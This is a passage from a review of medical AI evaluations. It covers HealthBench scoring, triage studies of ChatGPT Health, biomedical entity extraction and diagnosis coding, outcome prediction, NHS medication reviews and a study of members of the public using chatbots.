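NOHARM covers only doctors' questions to specialists, while HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers a much wider range of conversations, including patients'. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build its 5,000 conversations, of which 1,000 form a harder subset. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* adds that the conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages and come with 48,000 grading criteria. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, or that it asks about other medicines. GPT-4.1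 grades each answer against the criteria, and its grades agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors' grades agreed with one another.

A HealthBench score means little without the name of the version, as the early, now outdated results show. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full set and 0% on the harder one, while o3 scored 59.8% and 31.6%. On a third version, limited to criteria that several physicians had validated, all seven models tested scored between 83% and 93%.

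The worst-of-k score addresses consistency. Researchers collect several answers to the same question, draw k of them at random, and keep the lowest score. The published figure is the expected value of that lowest score. Suppose that a model gives ten answers, nine worth 80% and one worth 20%. The chance that a draw of k answers includes the bad one is k/10, so the expected worst score is 80 − 6k:

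| Answers drawn (k) | Expected worst score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% |

An average of 74% would still leave one patient in ten with the bad answer. On HealthBench, the worst-case score of models from 2025 was about a third below their average. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used the same measure on 60 other cases, with ten answers to each. The score fell by about a third for MedGPT, a medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Claude 3.7 ended below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models are all out of date, and OpenAI's newer published results are ordinary scores, which don't measure how bad the worst answer is.

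Those newer results come from HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 63.4% for that model, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1%. OpenAI built the test, ran the Claude models on it and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Each score is the model's best across effort settings, so users on the default setting may get weaker answers.

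The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' written answers scored 43.7 on the same test in April 2026, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Without that product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. About 11 of the 15 points between the product and the physicians came from the set-up around the model or from how that set-up was tested. The leading general-purpose models that spring scored 0 to 4 points higher than the physicians.

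The selection of cases probably lowered the models' scores, so they should score higher on everyday questions. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) notes that about a third of the conversations came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

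### Experts, graders and length

Scores like these depend on the experts agreeing with each other. NOHARM's raters agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, but they counted as agreeing whenever their three ratings lay within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although a 7 makes an omission mild and a 9 makes it severe. To keep this from inflating the rate of severe harm, Wu and colleagues called an error severe only when all three raters did. Most of the raters came from academic hospitals, and doctors elsewhere might expect fewer tests and referrals.

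The list contains only candidate actions supplied by eight models. If a newer model suggests an action that isn't on the list, it gets no credit for an excellent idea and no penalty for a dangerous one.

Without a list to grade against, the grader's own taste matters more. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, asked five language models to rate the harm in 2,849 medical answers directly. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for misinformation were less than half the panel's average.

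Changing the grader can move a score by more than the gap between leading models, even when the criteria stay the same. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to grade OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench. The resulting scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's own on the full set and 11.6 points higher on the hard set, but 6.4 points lower on the physician-validated criteria. The two teams may have run the model slightly differently, so the grader may not account for the whole difference.

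Longer answers have more chances to include a listed action. OpenAI adjusts its Professional scores for length. In NOHARM, penalizing answers longer than the experts' longest reference barely changed the models' ranking. Length therefore doesn't explain which models lead, though it could still explain part of their lead over physicians.

Models with nearly the same overall score can also differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health, with three runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%, but 27.0% of Sonnet's answers contained an unsafe recommendation or omission, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. The rate for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12.8%. These rates are mostly higher than NOHARM's, but the two benchmarks define an unsafe answer differently, so the comparison doesn't show that women's health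 is a harder field.

### Fifteen scenarios behind a triage curve

Triage, deciding how soon a patient needs care, is simpler to score because the answer can be a single level of urgency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases from 21 clinical domains (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They used 16 versions of each case, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that could sway the judgement, such as relatives playing down the symptoms.

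Half of the cases had two acceptable answers, and the chatbot chose one of them 96% of the time. The main results come from the other half, which had a single correct answer.

| Correct answer | Scenarios | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% |

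The emergency figure comes from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each appeared once with measurements and once with symptoms only. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. Pooling the six scenarios would raise emergency accuracy from 48% to 83%. Both figures depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate for emergencies in general.

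The same problem is clearer in the results by domain, where accuracy was 100% in endocrinology, 12.5% in lung disease and 3% in gastroenterology. Each figure is based on 32 responses to a single scenario. The 3% in gastroenterology means that the chatbot nearly always sent a young adult with minor rectal bleeding to a doctor when the reference answer was to stay at home.

Small changes in the message affected some responses. In cases with two acceptable answers, the remark that could sway the chatbot raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%, which again suggests that answers are least stable when more than one is defensible. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a banner with crisis resources appeared in all 16 versions, but in none when the message also included normal test results. The chatbot's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and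 it didn't predict accuracy within a given case.

### The reply

Pulse Today reported that OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. The test did include instructions that a patient would not usually give. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) tested how much these instructions mattered in two studies covering eleven model configurations and six formats. In the first, they wrote their own asthma case and asked each model to answer 25 times with a letter and 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of its letter answers and all 25 of its free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of its letter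 answers and all 25 of its free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

In the second study, they gave six models the 60 original cases, and the effect went the other way.

| Wording and answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
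| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Changing the answer format can therefore create or remove the failure. Much of the change arises when a grader has to convert a free-text answer into a lettered choice. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically wrote that the patient should check blood sugar and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders scored this as "within 24–48 hours". About 60% of all free-text answers made the next step depend on information the patient didn't yet have, and a single exchange gives the patient no chance to report back.

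Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the reference answer for asthma. The patient can speak in full sentences after four uses of an inhaler, and the clinician who audited their results thought care within 24–48 hours was appropriate. This is one clinician's view, whereas three physicians had agreed closely on the original labels (a kappa of 0.90) and cited asthma guidelines. The objection is strongest for the version without measurements, which was still labeled an emergency after the blood gas and breathing results supporting that label were removed.

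Format explains only part of the results. ChatGPT Health's errors on the asthma case more likely came from the model or the way OpenAI had set it up. With the original prompt and the measurements included, the six newer models sent the patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, which the original researchers recorded as running on a small version of GPT-5, failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses. The patient's details varied across those 16 responses, but ChatGPT Health also gave the wrong answer to the version that matches the other models' prompt. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising urgent cases and asking for context, so the January result probably doesn't describe the current product.

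### Urgency is a different scale from expertise

The triage curve peaks at intermediate urgency and the survey's results peak for intermediate clinicians, but neither pattern supports the other, because urgency measures how soon a patient needs care, not how hard the case is. A first-year student can recognise a stroke from sudden weakness on one side, while specialists may disagree about whether to treat a slightly underactive thyroid that can wait for weeks.

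The peak may also have nothing to do with expertise. A model that avoids both extremes will do well on the two middle answers and badly on the outer ones. If it always chose at random between "within weeks" and "within 24–48 hours", it would score about 50% on each of those levels and zero at either end. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that models could favour the middle answers because their training data contains few extreme cases, but the perfect results on four textbook emergencies count against a simple version of this explanation.

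No clinicians answered the 60 cases for comparison, and the researchers didn't write the cases for different stages of training. The test therefore can't be used to compare a model's consistency at junior, intermediate and senior levels.

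## Extracting, coding and predicting from biomedical text and records

Much biomedical work with text consists of extracting or coding information rather than answering questions from patients or examiners. A researcher may want every chemical named in ten thousand abstracts, and a hospital needs billing codes for the patients it discharged yesterday. This invented sentence from a hospital record can illustrate the main tasks: "A woman on warfarin for atrial fibrillation developed severe gastrointestinal bleeding after taking trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary tract infection."

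| Task | What the model must return | For this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | Every name of a given kind, copied exactly | Diseases: atrial fibrillation, gastrointestinal bleeding, urinary tract infection |
| Relation extraction | How two named things are related | The two drugs interact |
| Document classification | Topics from a fixed list | Adverse drug reaction |
| Diagnosis coding | Codes from an official classification | K92.2 for the bleeding, and codes for the other conditions |
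| Outcome prediction | A probability | The chance that she returns to hospital within 30 days |

Researchers usually score the first four tasks with F1. The ordinary version counts every item equally, whereas NOHARM's version weighted each action by its importance. Suppose the answer key lists the three diseases in the table, and a model marks "atrial fibrillation" and "severe gastrointestinal bleeding". Under exact matching, one of its two marks is right (precision 50%) and it has found one of the three diseases (recall 33%), so F1 is 40%. If the model had left out "severe", precision would be 100%, recall 67% and F1 80%. Some studies give credit for any overlap with the right phrase, which would make F1 80% in both cases.

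### Small fine-tuned models against GPT-4 and GPT-5

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PMC LLaMA, a Llama model further trained on biomedical papers and textbooks, on 12 benchmarks. It compared their results with the best published scores of much smaller language models, such as BioBERT, that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task. All four large models date from 2022 or 2023, so the results are out of date. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on ten of the benchmarks with the same prompts and data. These are the F1 scores for extraction and classification.

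| Task | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-5, five examples | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 80% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Disease names | 58% | 64% | 69% | 91% |
| Chemical–protein relations | 33% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| Drug interactions | 30% | 33% | 79% (GPT-4o) | 79% |
| Cancer topics | 71% | 71% | 77% | 89% |
| COVID-19 topics | 59% | 61% | 66% | 89% |

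General-purpose models have caught up with specially trained models on drug interactions, where GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. They have narrowed the gap elsewhere, but GPT-5 was still 22 points behind on disease names and 23 points behind on COVID-19 topics. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors may have narrowed the gap further.

On examination questions, GPT-4 did better than the small fine-tuned models, answering 72% of MedQA correctly zero-shot against 42% for the best of them. GPT-5 reached 96%. GPT-4 led by 30 points here, although it trailed by 50 on another biomedical task. Neither the discipline nor the seniority of a comparison group would predict a difference that large.

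Part of the gap between GPT-4 and a small fine-tuned model in text summaries comes from the scoring. ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of how many word sequences a summary shares with the original abstract, gave the fine-tuned model 43% and GPT-4 24%. When two health professionals rated 50 of the summaries from 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.76) and clearly higher for readability (4.73 against 4.05), but lower for completeness (3.57 against 4.02). ROUGE-L therefore reflected a real weakness in GPT-4's summaries but overstated it.

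Fine-tuning can lose its advantage when training data is scarce. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Jahan, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) tested four general-purpose models zero-shot on 26 datasets. They beat fine-tuned models only on datasets with small training sets, and did much worse than fine-tuned models where the training sets were large. No single model was best at everything. The four models are now out of date, but the result makes sense for newer ones, because a small model has little to learn from when there are few training examples.

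### The rules behind a label

A model that passes medical examinations can surely recognise atrial fibrillation as a disease, but it may not follow the conventions that a dataset's annotators agreed on. For example, annotators must decide whether "severe" is part of the name in "severe bleeding", and whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is one chemical or two. Either answer is medically sound, but only the one that matches the annotations is scored as correct. An instruction to mark every disease doesn't specify these conventions, but a model can learn them from thousands of labelled sentences.

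Chen and colleagues' results for disease names fit this explanation. Llama 2 scored 22% zero-shot and 87% after fine-tuning on the dataset. PMC LLaMA, which had extra training on biomedical text, reached 84% after the same fine-tuning. Llama 2 had evidently lacked the labelled sentences, and training on more medical text did not make up for them.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from mistakes about where a name starts or ends. Of 960 disease mentions, the large models marked at most 512 exactly right, while a fine-tuned BioBERT marked 863 exactly right and made 111 wrong marks. Chen and colleagues also report 269 boundary errors for BioBERT, which can't be correct. Under exact matching, each boundary error counts as a wrong mark, and adding 269 to the 111 would give BioBERT an F1 of about 78%, not the 89% they report.

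Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2026), in *GLiNER-BioMed*, separated finding names from classifying them more cleanly. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, scored 36% when asked to do both in eight datasets, and 79% when given the correct phrases and asked only for the type of each. In one dataset its score rose from 58% to 100%, but that dataset has only one label, so 100% was guaranteed. The rise from 24% to 82% on N2C2, a dataset of clinical records, is better evidence.

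The model did badly at classification mostly where labels overlapped. A headache caused by a tablet, for example, is both an adverse drug event and a symptom. On CADEC, a collection of patients' own reports about medicines, the model scored only 33% even when given the phrases to classify, and 86% of its errors came from labelling adverse drug events as symptoms.

Yazdani and colleagues' main result is that their own model, GLiNER-BioMed, outscored the generative models with fewer than half a billion parameters. They trained it partly on 105,000 biomedical passages that OpenBioLLM models had labelled. Without training on the eight test datasets, it scored 59.8%, with credit for overlapping phrases. The best generative model, UniNER-7B, scored 48.6%, and Qwen3-32B scored 37.7%.

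This comparison shows that a small model built for finding names can beat generative models many times its size. Yazdani and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether GLiNER-BioMed would beat the leading general-purpose models.

Models also needed very few labelled passages to learn a dataset's rules. Fine-tuning a second version of GLiNER-BioMed on ten passages from each dataset raised its score from 54.9% to 70.4%.

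Some kinds of names remain hard to identify even after full fine-tuning. On one set of articles, the GLiNER-BioMed models scored above 91% on chemicals but only 83% to 84% on diseases. Across the datasets, they scored 79% on genes and proteins and 91% to 92% on DNA variants. GPT-5 also did much better on chemicals than on diseases, probably because disease names are often descriptive phrases with no clear start or end, whereas a drug usually has one fixed name. Scores can therefore differ between subjects because of how people write about them, even when neither subject is medically harder.

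### Reasoning, examples and gene variants

Asking a model to reason step by step helps with examination questions but may not help with labelling. Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) tested BioMistral and two sizes of Llama 2 in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*. On classification, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 40% with a plain prompt and 36% with step-by-step reasoning. Adding passages from PubMed or Wikipedia to the reasoning prompt cut the score to about 16%. Such passages contain medical facts but not the rules for labelling the text, and irrelevant passages can mislead the model.

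For the largest model, plain prompts did best on classification but not on entity recognition, although Nagar and colleagues write that plain prompts did best on both. Step-by-step reasoning raised that model's entity recognition score from 8.6% to 10.3%, though both scores are too low to be useful. The models averaged about 30% on public datasets and 12% on private ones, which suggests that some public test material was in their training data.

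These models were weak by today's standards, and reasoning models have since done well at a related task in genetics. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu, 2025) tested models on sentences about single-letter DNA variants and traits or diseases. The models had to classify each sentence as reporting an association, reporting that there was none, or being inconclusive.

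On this task, giving a model one example of each label in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 of 89% this way, the same as the best fine-tuned model. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 81% with no examples, 86% with one example of each label and 87% after fine-tuning.

Examples helped much less when the model had to grade an association as weak, moderate or strong, based on cues such as hedging words and reported statistical significance. On this task, o1 scored 38% with examples, while a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 60%. The reader of a genetics paper can easily tell that an association exists, but the annotators largely decide where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins.

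Cell-type annotation probably has the same problem. A model must name a group of cells from their most active genes, but laboratories differ in how finely they classify cells. If the answer key lists "memory CD8 T cell", the answer "T cell" is biologically correct but may still be marked wrong.

Findings differ on how much the choice of examples matters. Monajatipoor, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs in Biomedical* that well-chosen examples raised F1 for entity recognition by about 15% to 20%. Chen and colleagues used the training cases most similar to each new text as examples and saw no such benefit for entity recognition. For COVID-19 topics, however, GPT-4 scored 71% with five similar cases and 59% with a single fixed example.

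Examples can also fix the form of a model's answers. When Llama 2 assigned cancer topics zero-shot, 102 of its 315 responses failed to address the task, and some were requests for the list of topics. With a single example, all of its responses addressed the task.

### Diagnosis codes

A few examples can't teach a model the whole International Classification of Diseases, whose tenth revision (ICD-10) has more than 70,000 codes in the American version. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested models on German tumour diagnoses. Including five examples in the prompt changed exact accuracy by −1 to +4 percentage points, while fine-tuning added about 40 points for most models.

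Other coding studies found similar gains from fine-tuning. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), Llama 3 70B's F1 score for exact diagnosis codes rose from 18% zero-shot to 70% after fine-tuning, though the patient notes were synthetic. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, training GPT-4o mini and a Llama model on 74,260 codes with their descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, exact matches reached 69% after further training, and the broader category was right in 87% of cases.

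Nearly all models do poorly on rare codes. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports macro-F1, an average in which a rare code counts as much as a common one. A small classifier trained on 10,400 hospital admissions scored 8.2%, while Google's much larger medical model MedGemma-27B, with no training for the task, scored 7.6%.

Models without special training do far better when they have fewer codes to choose from. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, models with 7 to 12 billion parameters coded tumours from German urologists' notes with more than 85% accuracy. Urologists see a limited range of tumours, which probably helped.

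*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on choosing medical codes from a shortened list. A search engine found candidate codes from a primary care classification for 437 Portuguese clinical expressions, and the models picked the best match for each. Without fine-tuning, 28 of the models had an F1 above 80%. The models could evidently understand the expressions, so much of the difficulty in ordinary coding must be recalling the exact code.

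Coding also requires knowing the coding rules, which doctors don't always know either. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* compared GPT-4o with surgeons and professional coders on operations for meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The coders were nearly perfect. The surgeons were no better than GPT-4o at choosing the optimal codes, although they understood the operations far better than any coder. GPT-4o's most common mistake was to add a code for skull repair when the report described in detail how the surgeon had put the piece of bone back. This sounds like a repair, but the rules don't allow that code for it.

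The right code can depend on who needs it. According to the German urology study, hospitals choose billing codes partly to get the best payment, while cancer registries need codes that describe the tumour itself. Even a model with perfect medical knowledge would have to learn whether it was coding for billing or for a registry.

### Predicting what happens to a patient

For predictions, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Suppose two patients who returned to hospital had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who did not had scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The returning patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUROC depends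 only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built five tests from 668,331 notes at New York University's hospitals. Models had to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the patient's other illnesses, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. They also trained a small model, Lang1-1B, on hospital records and web text, then fine-tuned it on each task.

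| Model | How they used it | Mean AUROC | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | Fine-tuned | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Fine-tuned | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) | Zero-shot | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% on predicting death and between 60% and 71% on the other four tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published medical literature describes the signs of approaching death well but contains little about what leads insurers to refuse a claim. GPT-4o scored below 70% on all five tasks. The researchers had to estimate its probabilities from repeated answers, which may have lowered its score.

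Lang1's reading comprehension improved during its initial training on hospital records, but its zero-shot predictions stayed close to chance or below. To predict well, it had to be fine-tuned on notes paired with what later happened to the patient. What it learned also applied outside New York. A version fine-tuned there predicted readmission at a Boston hospital almost as well as one fine-tuned on Boston's data (a difference of 1.2 points).

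Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results for general-purpose models in *ClinicRealm*, at least for written notes. They used MIMIC, a research database from the same Boston hospital. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, both zero-shot, predicted death from notes written in the first 24 hours with AUROCs of 90.8% and 89.8%, compared with 88.0% for the best small fine-tuned model.

Structured records, which hold laboratory values and other measurements in tables, gave the opposite result. GPT-5 scored 81.3% for predicting death, while a conventional deep-learning model trained on the full dataset scored 94.3%. For predicting readmission, the scores were 65.7% and 82.5%. Conventional models lost much of this advantage when trained on only ten patients, when the best scored 80.0% for predicting death.

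The two studies disagree on how well models predict readmission from notes. GPT-5 scored 86.3% in ClinicRealm, far above any general-purpose model's zero-shot score in the New York study. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) also used MIMIC, and every method it tested predicted readmission at close to chance. Clinicians rated the best ClinicRealm model's explanations for its readmission predictions only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety. The high score may depend on how Zhu and colleagues selected patients or defined readmission, so hospitals shouldn't rely on it.

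Predictions of death are more consistently accurate across studies. In *MedJev* (2026), a zero-shot language model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 92.6%, against 87.9% for logistic regression on word frequencies. At predicting stays longer than a week, logistic regression was 4.5 points better. Signs of severe illness are much the same everywhere, but the length of a stay also depends on how the particular hospital works.

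A model can rank patients well by risk of death and still be badly wrong about how many will die. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. Of the 5,666 records in the test set, 16% were for patients who died within that time. The table gives averages over the 11 cancers.

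| Prompt | Predicted to die | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original wording | 69% | 46.9% | 82.8% |
| Zero-shot, wording matched to the few-shot prompt | 36% | 75.1% | 85.8% |
| Five random patients as examples | 18% | 82.7% | 80.9% |
| Five similar patients as examples | 18% | 82.8% | 81.8% |

The examples raised accuracy because they showed the model that most patients survive. They didn't help it identify who would die, and the AUROC fell. Random patients raised accuracy as much as similar ones, so the model was not reasoning from comparable cases. Even with examples, accuracy was slightly below the 83.6% achieved by predicting survival for everyone. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also ranked patients best without examples.

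Zhan and colleagues then kept the zero-shot prompt with the matched wording and changed only the score above which they counted a prediction as death. They set this threshold separately for each cancer, using patients with known outcomes, and accuracy on new patients rose to 86.5%. At least with these models, a hospital that has such outcome data would do better to use it to set the threshold than to put it in the prompt.

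## Studies with clinicians, patients and live records

In most of the tests described so far, the model worked from a prepared case. In ordinary use, the facts come from a record kept for other purposes, or from a person who may not know which facts matter. A bad result can then occur because the model gives bad advice despite having the facts it needs, because it never receives those facts, or because nobody follows its good advice. More medical knowledge should make the first problem rarer, but it may do little about the other two.

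### Medication reviews on NHS records

A medication review checks whether each of a patient's medicines is still safe and necessary. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a model do these reviews using records from a region of England's National Health Service (NHS) that covers 2.1 million adults. The records held coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, with about 1,000 events per patient on average, but no free-text notes. The researchers selected 300 patients, deliberately including many with known prescribing risks, and kept 277 after removing faulty records.

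The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It was not fine-tuned for the task, had no drug reference to search, and processed each record once. The prompt told it to act as an expert clinician, cite dated evidence, consider whether the patient was near the end of life, and propose specific actions. The prompt contained no worked patient cases, so this was zero-shot use, but it included a sample of a well-phrased recommendation (to stop the heart medicine verapamil immediately).

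One clinician with expertise in medication safety marked every issue the model raised, looked for issues it had missed, and judged the proposed action.

| Clinician's verdict | Patients |
|---|---|
| Needed a change | 206 |
| Needed a change, and the model flagged a problem | 206 |
| Needed a change, and the model identified every issue correctly | 121 |
| Needed a change, and the model also proposed the right action | 71 |
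| Needed no change | 71 |
| Needed no change, and the model flagged nothing | 59 |

The model was completely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). It did much better with patients who needed no change (83%) than with those who needed one (34%). Its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more.

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five types.

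| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting a specialist |
| Ignoring the patient's situation | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped months earlier |
| Misunderstanding UK practice | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
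| Factual error | 25 | Mistaking a brand of angina medicine for an opioid |
| Unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

They conclude that errors of context outnumber factual errors by six to one, so giving the model more facts would not prevent most errors. But they also describe the misunderstandings of UK practice as a gap in the model's basic knowledge, and counting those as factual errors would reduce the ratio to about two to one.

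Some of these failures came partly from the set-up. The frail woman's wishes might have been in notes that the model never received, and the model was instructed to act decisively and could not ask for more information. The ramipril error was more clearly the model's fault, because it was told in the prompt that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

In the only failure that counted as potentially severe, the model advised immediately stopping verapamil in a patient who took it to control heart rate. The prompt may have encouraged this error, because its sample recommendation was very similar, although a single case can't show that the model copied it. If somebody had followed the model's advice without checking, 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm.

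### Ten reviews of the same record

Normand and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each record. A second language model scored the outputs from 0 to 1 against the clinician's judgements. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had highly consistent results, defined as a standard deviation below 0.1 in their scores. A patient's best and worst runs differed by 0.55 on average. The scoring model's own inconsistency explains little of this variation, because its scoring varied much less than the reviews did.

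However, the 14.2% figure describes scores and may make the advice look less stable than it was. The answer key came from the clinician's comments on one run, so a later run could lose marks for raising a different but reasonable issue. For a patient with no problems, a single changed verdict moves the score from 1 to 0.

The model's yes-or-no verdicts avoid these complications. After flagging a patient once, the model flagged the same patient again in 96.4% of later runs, but after clearing a patient, it did so again in only 62.9%. A patient with nothing wrong could therefore easily be cleared in one run and flagged in the next. On multiple-choice tests, by comparison, fairly recent commercial models changed about one answer in twenty.

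The clinician saw the model's output before judging it, which probably made the clinician more likely to agree with it. Normand and colleagues estimate this bias at 7.9 percentage points or more, because the clinician agreed with the model's verdict for 95.7% of patients, while they calculated that two runs of the model would give the same verdict only 87.8% of the time. But a model can be right more often than its runs match. If it answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and its errors are random, two runs will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A match rate of 87.8% is compatible with accuracy of up to about 93.5%, so the bias could be much smaller than they estimate.

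### Members of the public with a chatbot

The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

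The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, zero-shot. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

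On average, the rate fell by 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Missing information explains part of the drop in performance during conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

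Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than the models' full list. People without an assigned chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The results were different for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in under 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The models made many mistakes even when given all the facts, and their exchanges with participants added fewer.

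The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate, as one pair of conversations shows. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant who received the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleeding, and a layperson may not know to mention it. Still, both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also mean meningitis. Either message should have led to urgent advice, or at least a question about how the headache began.

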